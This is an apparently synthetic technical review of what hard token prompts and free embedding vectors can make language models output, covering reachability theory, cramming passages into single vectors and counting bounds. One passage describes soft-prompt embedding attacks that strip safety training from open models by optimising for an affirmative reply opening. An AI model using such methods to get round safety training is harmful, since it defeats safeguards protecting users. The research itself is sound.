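# What language models can be made to do through free embedding vectors and through real tokens

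## What does it mean for a prompt to reach a behaviour?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. People steer the model mainly through the prompt, the text they give it, and much safety research studies which outputs a prompt can produce. The network converts text into lists of numbers to compute with, and anyone who has a copy of the network can instead supply numbers that no text would produce. What a model can be made to do may therefore depend on whether the person steering it uses text or numbers. It also depends on how that person defines success.

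### From text to the first layer

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Each model has a fixed list of V tokens, called its vocabulary. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023), which studies prompting as a control theory problem, gives V as 30,000 for the Llama model family and 65,536 for the Falcon family.

The model stores an embedding matrix E with V rows and d columns. Row i is the embedding of token i, a vector of d real numbers learned in training. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, write the lookup of a prompt's embeddings as a matrix multiplication. A prompt of L tokens becomes a matrix with L rows and V columns. Each row has a 1 in the column for its token and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying this matrix by E gives a matrix with L rows and d columns, which contains the tokens' embeddings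 in order. The network's first layer receives only these embeddings, so the tokens affect later computation only through them. Later layers mix information between positions and transform it. The model then computes V scores from the final vector at the last position, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities for the next token. The model appends the chosen token, looks up its embedding, and repeats the process.

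A hard prompt is made of real tokens, while a soft prompt is made of vectors supplied directly, without looking up tokens. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) embed the n tokens of a query in the usual way, then put p vectors of d numbers each, which belong to no token, in front of them. The network processes all p + n vectors as if they had come from text. Its weights stay fixed, and gradient descent (repeated small adjustments that lower the error) changes only the p new vectors. This requires white-box access, meaning that the person can set the model's internal numbers. With black-box access, they could only send text and read replies.

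Researchers used soft prompts in 2021 to save storage. The standard way to fit a model to a task was to retrain all its weights, which meant storing a full copy for each task. For the largest version of T5, the Google model that Lester and colleagues used, each copy was 11 billion numbers. A soft prompt of five vectors for the same model takes 20,480 numbers, so d is 4,096. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of English comprehension, soft prompts of 100 vectors matched full retraining at the 11-billion size but did worse in smaller models. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, proposed a related method that places free vectors at every layer as well as at the input. Both methods were meant for adapting models to legitimate tasks. An embedding attack works the same way, but optimises a soft prompt to produce output the developer did not intend.

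### Two spaces to search

With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^L hard prompts of length L. For a vocabulary of 30,000 and a length of ten, that is about 6 × 10^44, which is huge but finite. A hard prompt can't be changed in arbitrarily small steps, because there are no tokens between one token and the next.

Soft prompts of length L fill a continuous space of L × d dimensions. Ten vectors for the large T5 model contain 40,960 numbers, each of which can take any real value. The model's error changes smoothly as these numbers change, so gradient descent can adjust them. Hard prompts of length L are V^L isolated points in this space, one for each way of filling the L positions with rows of E.

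### When has a prompt reached an output?

The simplest test of whether a prompt reaches a behaviour uses greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token, so each input has exactly one output. For a given model, query x and desired output y, a prompt reaches y if the model outputs y when given the prompt followed by x. Bhargava and colleagues define their "reachable set" this way, as all the outputs that some prompt of at most k tokens produces. They exclude the trivial case in which the person steering the model writes y into the transcript.

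*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a loss threshold instead. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model outputs y and then stops. A prompt solves the pair (x, y) with loss α if the loss is at most α, which means that probability is at least e^(−α).

When a model samples its output, any definition of reaching a behaviour needs a probability threshold. Softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so without a threshold every string would count as reachable from every prompt. A well-trained model can already reach any meaningful sentence with non-zero probability, so *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto et al., 2023) requires a probability close to one in its definition of a controllable model.

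The greedy test and the loss test can give different results. If the total loss on a string is below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the string has a probability above one half. Each of its tokens must then also have a probability above one half at its turn, so greedy decoding will output the string. But greedy decoding can also output a string that is very unlikely as a whole. If each token in a 100-token string is the most likely option at its turn, with a probability of 0.5, greedy decoding produces the string every time, while sampling produces it about once in 10^30 attempts. Passing the greedy test therefore doesn't show that a product that samples is likely to produce the string.

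### Why one reachable set contains the other

An output is token-reachable if some hard prompt within a stated length reaches it, and embedding-reachable if some soft prompt within that length does. Every token-reachable output is also embedding-reachable, because the rows of E for the hard prompt's tokens can be supplied as a soft prompt. The first layer receives the same matrix in both cases, so the output is the same. This holds for any model and any length, under either test of success.

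There are far more soft prompts than token prompts, but they don't necessarily reach more behaviours, because many inputs can lead to the same output. If a model ignored its prompt altogether, both kinds of prompt would reach the same behaviours. Showing that soft prompts reach further requires a counting argument, a theorem about a class of models, or an example of a behaviour that only a soft prompt reaches.

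In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict coin flips, using sequences from coins of every possible bias. They then looked for a prefix that would make a network predict flips of a coin with a bias of 0.2 as well as anyone who knew the bias could. The vocabulary has two symbols, so there are only 64 hard prefixes of length six, and the researchers tried them all. None gave optimal predictions, but a soft prefix of six vectors did. Because the search covered every hard prefix of that length, poor searching can't explain the shortfall.

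The ideal predictor for this training data follows Laplace's rule, so after a hard prefix of six flips with h heads, it puts the chance of heads at (h + 1)/8. The available values nearest to 0.2 are 0.125 and 0.25. Worse, six flips are so little evidence that the estimate keeps changing with each new flip. With a prefix of 98 flips, 19 of them heads, the estimate is exactly 0.2 and hardly changes afterwards. More generally, according to Genewein and colleagues, if the target is one of the tasks covered in training, some hard prefix will bring an idealised predictor close to the best possible performance, provided the prefix may be long enough. The gap in their experiment was found at length six, and a claim that tokens cannot produce an output means little unless it specifies the prefix length.

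Soft prompts have limits too. When the target was a mixture of two coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, no prefix of real tokens or soft vectors gave optimal predictions, even when the soft prefix was lengthened to 25 vectors. Retraining all the weights did. In *When do prompting and prefix-tuning work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) also conclude from theory that soft prompting and prefix-tuning are strictly less expressive than full retraining, even though the embedding space is more expressive than the token space.

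Li and Liang had already ranked the options by expressive power, from discrete prompts (lowest) to free embeddings at the input to free vectors at every layer (highest). Each of the higher two can reproduce whatever the option below it puts into the network, but how much more it can do has to be measured. On a task of turning tables of restaurant data into sentences, free vectors at every layer scored 69.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written references. Free input embeddings scored 62.2 with ten vectors and 48.1 with one. The comparison included no discrete prompts, so their place in the ranking rests only on the argument that free embeddings can reproduce them.

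Li and Liang concluded that tuning the input alone was not expressive enough. Lester and colleagues found that it was, at least on SuperGLUE with a model of 11 billion weights, where even a single vector gave strong results. The two findings can both be right, because Li and Liang used a version of GPT-2 with 345 million weights and tested it on different tasks. A low score may also mean that a good soft prompt exists but gradient descent did not find it.

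### A string, a kind of behaviour, or a task

So far the target has been one output for one query. Papers on prompting address three different targets, and people often cite a result about one as if it covered the others. F(P, x) denotes the model's output on prompt P and query x.

An exact-string target requires a P for which F(P, x) = y, token for token. Li and Liang cite 2020 work by Subramani and colleagues showing that an older type of language model could reconstruct arbitrary sentences if one optimised a separate vector for each sentence, with each vector useful only for its own sentence.

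The requirement is looser for a behaviour class, because F(P, x) only has to fall in a set B of outputs that all count as the same behaviour, such as every answer that complies with a request. A theorem that short hard prompts cannot reach most long strings therefore does not rule out compliance, since a single reachable member of B is enough. Likewise, a prompt that makes a model comply does not show that anyone could dictate the model's exact words.

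For a task with queries x₁ to x_N and answers y₁ to y_N, a single prompt P must give F(P, xᵢ) = yᵢ for every pair. This is a much stronger requirement than each query having some prompt that works, since that prompt could change with the query and even contain the answer. Yu and colleagues adopt the stronger requirement, averaging the loss over the pairs.

Real experiments combine exact target strings with broader classes of behaviour. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) attacks the safety training of openly available models, optimising one soft prompt per harmful request in individual attacks and one soft prompt for many requests in universal attacks. The aim is compliance, which is a class of behaviour, but gradient descent needs a definite target. The paper therefore optimises for an exact string, a short affirmative opening to the reply, and lets the model continue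 from there. It judges success separately, by searching the reply for stock phrases of refusal and by running a classifier for toxic language. A success rate for a behaviour class therefore depends partly on how replies are judged. The paper notes that the phrase search can count a harmful answer as harmless because it contains an apology, or count nonsense as harmful because it doesn't.

### Whether a prompt exists and whether anyone can find it

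The definitions above require only that a prompt exists, and finding it can be hard. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a hard prompt exists for a given model and task is NP-complete, when the prompt's length can grow no faster than a fixed power of the length of the answers. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but no known method finds a solution quickly in every case. The result holds for greedy decoding, and even when the task is a single query with a single answer. Their proof builds a transformer that encodes a standard logic puzzle, so that finding the prompt would solve the puzzle. Because the result concerns the worst case, it does not show that prompts for Llama or any other ordinary model are hard to find, and often they are not.

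To estimate how often hard prompts can produce a chosen output, Bhargava and colleagues took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia and searched for short prompts that would make a model output the token that really came next. Ten tokens or fewer were enough more than 97 per cent of the time. When they drew the target at random from the model's whole ranking of next tokens, most of which are absurd continuations, the search succeeded for 46.43 per cent of targets on the smaller Falcon model. Nobody knows whether the other targets are reachable, because a failed search rules out a target only if it tried every possible prompt. Genewein and colleagues could try all 64 of their prefixes, but trying every ten-token prompt for Llama, at a billion a second, would take some 10^28 years. Bhargava and colleagues therefore describe their results as a lower bound on the reachable set.

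Searches over soft prompts also yield lower bounds, since gradient descent can settle on a poor solution, but they have the large advantage of a gradient to follow. Replacing each vector in an optimised soft prompt with its nearest token usually destroys the effect. Researchers looking for hard prompts mostly use the gradient only as a hint about which tokens to swap, and test each swap on the model. When soft prompts outperform hard ones in an experiment, some of the difference may come from outputs that no hard prompt of that length produces, and some from outputs that a hard prompt would produce but the search missed.

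## How much can one freely chosen vector make a model say?

The shortest possible soft prompt is a single vector. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how long a passage one vector can make a model reproduce. They put one free vector in an otherwise empty input and adjusted it until the model wrote out a chosen passage. Researchers now call this cramming. The model's weights stay fixed, so the vector has to supply whatever the model could not have predicted about the passage.

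### Fitting a passage into a vector

For a target text of tokens x₁ to xₙ and an input vector e, the loss is

L(e) = −[log p(x₁ | e) + log p(x₂ | e, x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | e, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)].

Each term is large when the model assigns a low probability to the next correct token, given the vector and the correct tokens before it. Gradient descent changes only the d numbers in e. Kuratov and colleagues started from a random vector, allowed up to 5,000 steps, and stopped early if the model's top choice was right at every position. Each passage needs its own vector, and for the larger models and longer texts the optimization took 10 to 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

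They ran the procedure on 50 passages from old books at each of several lengths, and recorded the greatest length at which the model predicted more than 99 per cent of the tokens correctly. For Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, that was 1,568 tokens, or over a thousand English words. By comparison, a real token in the same position could produce at most 128,256 different outputs under greedy decoding, one for each token in the vocabulary.

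The books may well have been in the models' training data, so the researchers also tried fan fiction published after October 2024, which was not. The limit was again 1,568 tokens. It fell to 792 for words drawn at random from a list of 100,000. The random texts are the better test, because memory and grammar help little in predicting them, so nearly all the information has to come from the vector.

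The number of tokens a model can reproduce grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 512 tokens from one vector and 7,168 from 16, or 448 per vector. EleutherAI's much smaller Pythia-160M went from 80 tokens with one vector to 2,016 with 32, which nearly fills its 2,048-token context window. Extrapolating from these two models, Kuratov and colleagues estimate that 128 vectors would be enough for the larger Llama-3.1-8B to reproduce *The Hobbit*, which is about 120,000 tokens long.

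How close do these figures come to the most a vector could hold? A vector of 2,048 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, contains 32,768 bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 128,256 takes log₂ 128,256 bits, or just under 17, so the vector has room to specify about 1,931 tokens. In general the bound is

tokens ≤ (d × bits per number) / log₂ V.

The bound of 1,931 tokens is for Llama-3.2-1B, which produced 512. Vectors for Llama-3.1-8B have twice as many numbers (4,096), so its bound is also twice as high, at about 3,862 tokens.

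Comparing token counts with this bound flatters the vector, though. The bound treats all tokens as equally likely, whereas a model can predict much of an ordinary passage without help. Kuratov and colleagues therefore also measured information gain. A token to which the model gives a probability of 1/8 costs three bits (the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability), and adding up these costs over a text gives its total in bits. Information gain is the total without the vector minus the total with it:

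information gain = H(text) − H(text | e).

For Llama-3.1-8B the average gain was 4,866 ± 547 bits on the books, 4,769 on the fan fiction and 4,541 on the random words. The gains were similar even though the model could reproduce twice as many tokens of prose as of random words, because predictable text has fewer bits of surprisal per token. The number of bits a vector can account for seems to be roughly fixed for each model. The model can reproduce a text if its total surprisal without the vector is below that limit. When the total is higher, the vector reduces it by about the limit and the rest remains.

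The budget is about 7 per cent of the vector's nominal 65,536 bits, so the method does not save disk space. Kuratov and colleagues calculate that the vector takes up slightly more space than the plain text it reproduces.

### Why 99 per cent accuracy can produce the wrong text

The researchers computed the 99 per cent threshold using teacher forcing, which means they gave the model the correct previous tokens at every position. This is a serious weakness, because a model that generates text freely has to continue from its own output, including its mistakes.

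Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Progressive Cramming* and then let the models generate text. With Llama-3.1-8B and passages of 1,568 tokens, accuracy was 99.1 per cent under teacher forcing and 0.4 per cent under greedy decoding. The few errors under teacher forcing fell at the start, and the first and second tokens were wrong in all 50 texts. Under greedy decoding, the model was therefore continuing a different text, for which the vector had not been optimised. Tripling the weight of the first two tokens in the loss corrected the first token in most texts, but the second was still wrong in 96 per cent of them.

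Another set of runs in the same paper gives a much better average for the same model and length, 40 per cent under greedy decoding. The standard deviation is 49 points, so some texts came out almost whole and others hardly at all. Teacher-forced accuracy in those runs averaged 99.96 per cent, or less than one wrong token per text, so a single error in the wrong place can evidently ruin the output.

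Tarasov and colleagues then changed the procedure to allow no errors. Their method, progressive cramming, starts with the first token alone and optimises the vector until the model's top choice is correct. It then adds the rest of the text one token at a time, each time continuing from the current vector. It stops when a new token takes more than 1,000 steps, or the whole text more than 10,000. On 50 passages, Llama-3.1-8B reached 1,438 ± 380 tokens, with an information gain of 4,391 ± 1,408 bits. A smaller run with the same settings gave 1,064 ± 394 tokens, so the average is not very precise. Even so, most of the original capacity remains when no errors are allowed.

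It is less clear whether it survives in actual use. The paper's main tables list 100 per cent accuracy for these vectors under greedy decoding. In principle this must be true, because greedy decoding never leaves the text if the top choice is right at every position given the correct previous tokens. But according to an appendix, the Llama-3.1-8B vectors reproduced only 68.5 per cent when the researchers ran ordinary greedy decoding.

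The problem arises because generating token by token gives slightly different scores from processing the whole text at once. The software adds numbers in an order that depends on the length of the input, and the order affects the last digits of each score. The optimisation stops as soon as the right token's score exceeds the runner-up's by any amount, so where the lead is tiny, these differences can put another token first, and the rest of the text then goes wrong. Computing in higher precision did not fix the problem.

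Two other remedies worked better. Running the same computation during generation as during optimisation recovered most of the lost tokens. Tarasov and colleagues' other remedy was to require the right token to lead by at least one unit of score, and to weight the loss towards tokens that fell short. Greedy decoding then reproduced every text perfectly, but the average length fell to 700 tokens. So the figure of 1,438 applies to someone who controls exactly how the model's arithmetic runs, and 700 is the safer figure for anyone else.

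A model can reproduce a text perfectly under greedy decoding and still be unlikely to produce it when sampling. In a further experiment, the researchers divided the model's scores by a constant before computing the loss. With a constant of 0.1, even a slight lead for the right token counts as near certainty in the loss, so the optimisation does little to enlarge it. The model's top choice was then correct for 1,557 tokens, up from 1,424, but the information gain fell from 4,644 bits to 2,141. With that much uncertainty left, ordinary sampling would almost never produce the whole text.

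### Why some models take in more than others

Results from progressive cramming varied widely between models. The table shows Tarasov and colleagues' averages over 50 passages, measured with the top-choice test under teacher forcing. The last two columns come from a modified search, explained below.

| Model | Tokens, direct search | Information gain (bits) | Tokens, modified search | Information gain (bits) |
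|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,438 ± 380 | 4,391 | 1,697 ± 304 | 4,814 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 430 ± 65 | 1,639 | 500 ± 75 | 1,874 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 335 ± 61 | 1,208 | 957 ± 142 | 3,271 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 214 ± 109 | 783 | 697 ± 165 | 2,141 |

Google's Gemma-3-4B has the lowest figure under direct search, half that of Pythia-1.4B, although Gemma has nearly three times as many weights. Tarasov and colleagues suggest that the cause is something in its design or training, possibly a cap on the size of its output scores.

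The modified search points to another explanation, that a model which looks hard to control this way may only be hard to optimise. The search writes e = Wz + b, where z is a short list of numbers (32 for Gemma, 256 for the others), and optimises W, z and b together instead of adjusting the d numbers of e directly. The result is still one input vector of the usual size, but Gemma's figure more than tripled, to 697 tokens. In a smaller comparison, larger optimisation steps alone raised Gemma's figure from 287 to 558. These figures are lower bounds, since a search can miss vectors that work better, as the direct search did for Gemma.

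Some of the variation comes from the models themselves. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B both take vectors of 2,048 numbers, but in Kuratov and colleagues' experiments Pythia reproduced 160 tokens and Llama 512. Tarasov and colleagues kept only the first few layers of some models and briefly retrained what remained to repair the damage. Qwen3-8B reproduced 774 tokens with all 36 of its layers, 625 with the first eight, 304 with four, 180 with two and 119 with one. The vector was the same size each time, so the limit depends on how much computation the network can use to decode it.

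They conclude that capacity rises steadily with depth and size. SmolLM2-1.7B is an exception in their data: its capacity was higher with eight layers (455 tokens) than with all 24 (335). The direct search may have failed again here, since in the full model it found barely a third of the capacity that the modified search found.

### Reciting a text without being able to use it

In a transformer, each position gathers information from earlier positions in proportions set by attention weights, which add up to one. Tarasov and colleagues found that a crammed vector receives 20 to 60 per cent of the attention in some of the model's layers. This suggests that the vector works by taking attention away from other positions.

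They tested the idea by blocking attention to the vector in chosen layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The vector drew the most attention in late layers, but blocking attention to it in any one of them changed almost nothing. Blocking it in the earliest layers sharply reduced the model's ability to reproduce the text. The vector has its effect early, and the large share of attention it draws later is a result of that effect. Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B showed the same pattern. Attention can't be essential to cramming, because Kuratov and colleagues got Mamba-1.4B, which has no attention, to reproduce 512 tokens from one vector.

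A crammed vector also damages the model's other abilities. Tarasov and colleagues crammed the text of each question in two multiple-choice tests into a vector, then put that vector in front of the full question. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 61.9 to 40.8 per cent on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible ending for a passage, and from 63.5 to 43.3 per cent on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Guessing would score 25 per cent on either test. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge in which the model had to write its answer, accuracy dropped to near zero when the vector encoded the whole prompt, and none of the output could be read as an answer. A random vector in the same position did little harm, so the damage comes from what the optimisation put into the vector.

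The drop in HellaSwag accuracy and the model's ability to recite the text both depend on the first several layers attending to the vector. When the researchers blocked that attention, accuracy returned to normal and the model could no longer reproduce the text.

A model can recite a question perfectly from a vector and still answer it poorly, so the vector may not store the question's meaning. Tarasov and colleagues tested SmolLM2-1.7B on questions it could recite perfectly, replacing the original text with the vector. Accuracy fell from 52.4 to 34.6 per cent on HellaSwag. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, it fell from 36.7 to 22.9 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

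The geometry of the vectors also suggests that they don't represent meaning, since we would expect a representation of meaning to put the same text in roughly the same place each time. Kuratov and colleagues optimised vectors for the same 64-token passages from different random starting points and got vectors scattered across the space, often no more alike than vectors for different passages. Points on the straight line between two working vectors gave errors. Tarasov and colleagues found that equally good vectors for one text were about one and a half times as far from each other as from their common starting point. Putting a passage into lower case, which hardly changes its meaning, made the optimisation follow a markedly different path.

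The description of cramming as brittle steering that encodes "nothing transferable" is a fair account of what the model can do with the vector, but the vector still contains a lot of information. To make a model write 792 tokens of random words, it has to single out that sequence from an enormous number of others. The information is in a form that tells the model which token comes next but is of little use for anything else.

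The loss rewarded only recitation, so the experiments don't rule out a vector that a model could both recite from and reason about. Tarasov and colleagues call finding such a vector the central open problem. Methods that train for use rather than recitation compress text much less. For example, the In-Context Autoencoder (2024), which they cite, shortens text about fourfold while letting the model follow instructions about it.

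### From one text to many inputs

Cramming shows that someone who can set input vectors freely can make a model produce almost any text within the vectors' capacity, even meaningless text. This doesn't show that soft prompts can produce nearly any behaviour, because cramming concerns a single fixed output, while many behaviours are rules for responding to inputs that the person choosing the vector has not seen.

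A vector can make a model reproduce a target even when the input contains other text. Tarasov and colleagues put up to 1,024 tokens of ordinary text between the vector and the target, and SmolLM2-1.7B still reproduced about 360 tokens, compared with 335 without that text. However, they optimised each vector for only one input, with the intervening text known in advance.

When one vector has to work across many inputs, it can't produce every possible set of answers. Suppose it must make a model give an arbitrary list of yes-or-no answers to N questions. There are 2^N possible lists, but a Llama-3.1-8B vector contains 65,536 bits, so it has at most 2^65,536 settings. If each question is a combination of 17 yes-or-no inputs, there are 131,072 possible questions and 2^131,072 lists, and vectors can produce only a tiny fraction of those lists. If the capacity measured in cramming applied here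 too, a few thousand arbitrary answers would use it up.

Real tasks are far from arbitrary, and a model may already have most of the ability that a task requires. The vector then only has to select a behaviour, which probably explains how a single vector could do well on SuperGLUE with Lester and colleagues' largest model. A task is a harder test if it requires the model to respond to evidence in a way it did not learn in training.

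In coin-flip experiments by Genewein and colleagues, no soft prompt gave optimal predictions for a mixture of two coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. Each sequence in that task comes from one of the two coins, and the network has to infer which one from the flips.

No prefix of real tokens can make an ideal predictor for the training data predict the two-coin task perfectly. The predictor starts with all biases θ equally likely and updates their probabilities after each flip, so after h heads and t tails the probability of θ is proportional to θ^h (1 − θ)^t. This curve has only one peak, at h/(h + t). Predicting the two-coin task perfectly requires two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8, with nothing in between, and no values of h and t produce that.

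Suppose a sequence has had six heads and four tails. Someone who knows that only the two coins exist would now consider the 0.8 coin 16 times as likely as the other, and put the chance of heads on the next flip at 0.76. The ideal predictor trained on all biases puts it at 7/12, or 0.58. Adding a prefix of *a* heads and *b* tails changes this to (*a* + 7)/(*a* + *b* + 12). A balanced prefix pulls the estimate towards one half, and an unbalanced one favours one of the coins before the sequence has begun. Neither makes the predictor settle quickly on whichever of 0.2 and 0.8 fits the flips.

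This argument does not strictly cover soft prompts, because free vectors can put the network into internal states that no sequence of flips produces, so the evidence for soft prompts is experimental. Genewein and colleagues ran the tuning ten times with different random starting points, in a small transformer and in an LSTM (an older type of network that reads its input one step at a time), and it fell short of the optimum in both. Full retraining reached the optimum in both networks, and LoRA, a method that adds a small trainable correction to the weights, reached it in the transformer. Both networks could therefore reach the target when their weights were changed, but tuning only their input did not get them there. A better search might still find a soft prompt that works, and results from a network with a single attention layer may not apply to a large language model.

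They also tuned soft prompts for an untrained transformer with random weights. Six vectors brought its predictions close to the best possible on the two-coin task and on the task with every possible bias. The predictions got worse quickly after 50 flips, the length used in tuning, and the same approach had very little effect on an untrained LSTM. The transformer result complicates the idea that soft prompts only select what a network has already learned, because free vectors can evidently make an untrained transformer carry out a simple procedure, at least over short sequences.

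The two-coin limit also depends on what the network learned beforehand. If its training had covered only two coins, with biases of one third and two thirds, a prefix with equal numbers of heads and tails would leave both possibilities open, and a mixture of the two would be easy to reach. What a soft prompt can do across many inputs therefore depends on the model and the task, and the number of tokens that fit into a vector is a poor guide to it. Getting a safety-trained model to comply with requests in general may take far fewer than 4,000 bits, since the model can already answer questions and the vector only has to stop it from refusing.

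## What does theory say real tokens cannot reach?

A real token is one choice from a finite vocabulary, so it specifies far less than a free vector. This is enough to prove that short prompts made of real tokens can produce almost none of the possible long strings, whatever the model's weights are.

### Counting prompts and outputs

Under greedy decoding, the V^k hard prompts of length k can produce at most V^k different outputs for a fixed query. There are V^n strings of length n. If k is less than n, the share of these strings that some prompt produces is at most

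V^k / V^n = V^(k−n).

For V = 128,256, prompts of 10 tokens and outputs of 12, this share is 128,256^(−2), or about 6 in 100 billion. Each further output token makes it 128,256 times smaller. Including prompts shorter than 10 tokens barely changes the share, because there are far fewer of them.

Almost all strings remain out of reach even with sampling. The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one, so a prompt can give a probability of 1 per cent or more to at most 100 strings. If that probability counts as reaching a string, the share of strings that can be reached rises to at most 6 in a billion. More generally, one prompt can bring at most e^α strings to a loss of α or below, so V^k prompts can do this for at most V^k × e^α strings.

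Real models can fall short of the bound, because different prompts may lead to the same output. In *When do prompting and prefix-tuning work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi tried each of the 32,000 tokens of LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, as a one-token prompt and got 24,426 different completions. They then put a free vector in the same position and found 46,812 different ten-token outputs, without looking for all of them. The 32,000 one-token prompts can produce at most 32,000 outputs, so at least 14,812 of the outputs they found can't be produced by any single token. This follows from counting, so a poor search over tokens can't explain it.

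The count doesn't identify which strings the prompts miss, and most of them are gibberish. Suppose ordinary prose has about four bits of surprisal per token under a model. There are then roughly 2^48, or 3 × 10^14, typical passages of 12 tokens and some 10^51 prompts of ten tokens, so the count gives no reason to think any of those passages is unreachable. It also can't explain why the search by Bhargava and colleagues failed for more than half of their random targets on the smaller Falcon model, because those targets were single tokens and the possible prompts vastly outnumbered them.

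A prompt longer than the desired output can also contain that output. A model that copies reliably will output almost any string when the prompt includes the string and an instruction to repeat it. The bound therefore matters only for prompts shorter than the output.

### Short prompts and long answers

Yu and colleagues turn the count into a theorem about loss. They let the prompt grow with the answer, up to a length of c × L^d for an answer of L tokens, where c and d are positive constants. If d is below 1, the prompt grows more slowly than the answer. For a vocabulary of T tokens, any transformer and any query, they prove that some answer of length L has no such prompt with a loss of α or less, as soon as

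L > (c × log_T(T + 1) + α)^(1/(1−d)).

With a large vocabulary, log_T(T + 1) is almost exactly 1. If prompts can have up to √L tokens (c = 1, d = 1/2) and the loss is 0.69, which corresponds to a probability of one half, the right-hand side is 1.69², or about 2.9, so these prompts miss some three-token answers. The formula does not depend on the transformer, so a larger model or different training would not help.

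The same argument works when the prompt may be a fixed fraction c of the answer's length, as long as c is at least slightly below 1. The condition becomes L > α / (1 − c × log_T(T + 1)). For prompts nine tenths as long as the answer, and the same loss of 0.69, there is at least one answer of every length from seven tokens up that no prompt can produce. Yu and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a suitable prompt exists is NP-complete.

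A separate theorem of theirs limits how much a short prompt can help with a given long answer. For any fixed transformer and any d below 1, once the answer is long enough, no short prompt changes the average loss per token by more than an arbitrarily small amount. The proof estimates how far the prompt moves the model's scores after i tokens of the answer. This distance shrinks as i grows, because the prompt becomes a smaller part of the text the model reads.

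A short prompt can strongly affect a long output even if it barely lowers the average loss per token. The loss at each position assumes that the earlier tokens are correct, so after 500 tokens of a French answer, the model needs no prompt to continue in French. A large change at the start can also have little effect on the average. Suppose a prompt lowers the loss by 5 on each of the first ten tokens and no others. Over an answer of 1,000 tokens, the average falls by only 0.05, yet the whole answer becomes e^50 times as likely. A prompt that stops a model from opening with a refusal could have this kind of effect.

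### Very long prompts and the query

Yu and colleagues first prove a positive result about tasks in which one prompt has to serve N queries. Suppose that every answer has at most L tokens and that no query is the beginning of another. Then someone who knows the queries in advance can build a transformer that will give any set of answers when given the right hard prompt. The theorem allows a prompt of more than N × L tokens, which is enough to write out all the answers.

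If the answers can be arbitrarily long, there are sets of queries and a loss for which hard prompts cannot steer any transformer into every set of answers. This holds even if prompt length can grow as any fixed power of answer length. The proof constructs two queries for which any transformer's outputs become more and more alike as the prompt gets longer, so the model can't have a low loss on both when their target answers differ.

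There are too few short prompts to specify every pair of long answers, so the prompt has to get longer. The extra length does harm because it limits the attention each position can receive. An attention weight is a position's exponentiated score divided by the sum of the exponentiated scores of all n positions. In a fixed transformer with a finite vocabulary, the scores differ by at most some constant D, so no position can have a weight above e^D / n. As the prompt grows, the total weight on the few positions of the query shrinks towards zero.

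Yu and colleagues consider two queries of the same length with the same last token, and an answer y longer than either. For any transformer and any small ε, there are constants c and d > 1 such that if a prompt longer than c × len(y)^d gives y for one query with a loss of α, it also gives y for the other with a loss of at most α + ε. They call this the "Prompt Dominating Answer Phenomenon". If one such prompt has to give a different answer for each of N such queries, its average loss can't fall below about ln N, the loss from guessing evenly among the answers. With 100 queries, the typical probability of the right answer is then at most about 1 per cent.

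The theorem doesn't give a practical limit on prompt length, because its constants depend on the transformer and may be enormous. If one position's attention score is 20 above those of a million others, it gets 99.8 per cent of the attention. A model that has learned to produce such large differences could attend to its query despite a very long prompt. Yu and colleagues construct transformers for which prompts proportional in length to the answer avoid the problems of both short and long prompts, at least on some tasks. They don't show that trained models share this property.

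The finite number of prompts helps prompt writers because it leaves little room to memorise the sample queries. A short prompt that succeeds on many randomly drawn queries will therefore probably succeed on new ones. The number of queries needed for a given guarantee grows in proportion to the prompt's length. By the paper's formula, a prompt of up to 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256 needs about 200,000 sample queries for 95 per cent confidence that its success rate on new queries is within ten percentage points of the measured rate.

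These limits seem to conflict with several papers that call prompting "complete", meaning that prompts can make a transformer carry out any function or memorise any finite dataset. Yu and colleagues answer that the settings differ. Hu and colleagues (2025) and Wang and Lin (2025) use soft prompts. In theory, a vector of real numbers can hold more information without lengthening the prompt, so it avoids the conflict between specifying the answers and leaving the query visible. Other completeness results, by Qiu and colleagues and by Nakada and colleagues, rely on specially constructed transformers. The explanation is weaker for these results, because Yu and colleagues' theorem covers every transformer that fits their definition, including specially constructed ones. The results are compatible with the theorem only if their architecture or task falls outside that definition.

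### How one vector can hold a table of outputs

For any vocabulary size V and output length N, Petrov, Torr and Bibi construct a transformer with a single attention layer that can output any of the V^N possible strings, depending on one free input vector. With a real token in that position, the same transformer can produce at most V different strings.

*When do prompting and prefix-tuning work?* gives the construction in an appendix. The free vector has one entry for each position in the output. An entry of (Y − 1)/V specifies token number Y, where V is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of ten, the vector (0.3, 0.7, 0) stands for tokens 4, 8 and 1.

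The attention layer has two heads, units that gather information in parallel. One head always copies the free vector. The other produces a marker with a 1 in the entry for the current position and zeros elsewhere. At the first position, adding the free vector (0.3, 0.7, 0) and the marker (1, 0, 0) gives (1.3, 0.7, 0). The next layer subtracts 1 from every entry and replaces negative results with zero, which leaves (0.3, 0, 0). A further layer adds the entries to get x = 0.3.

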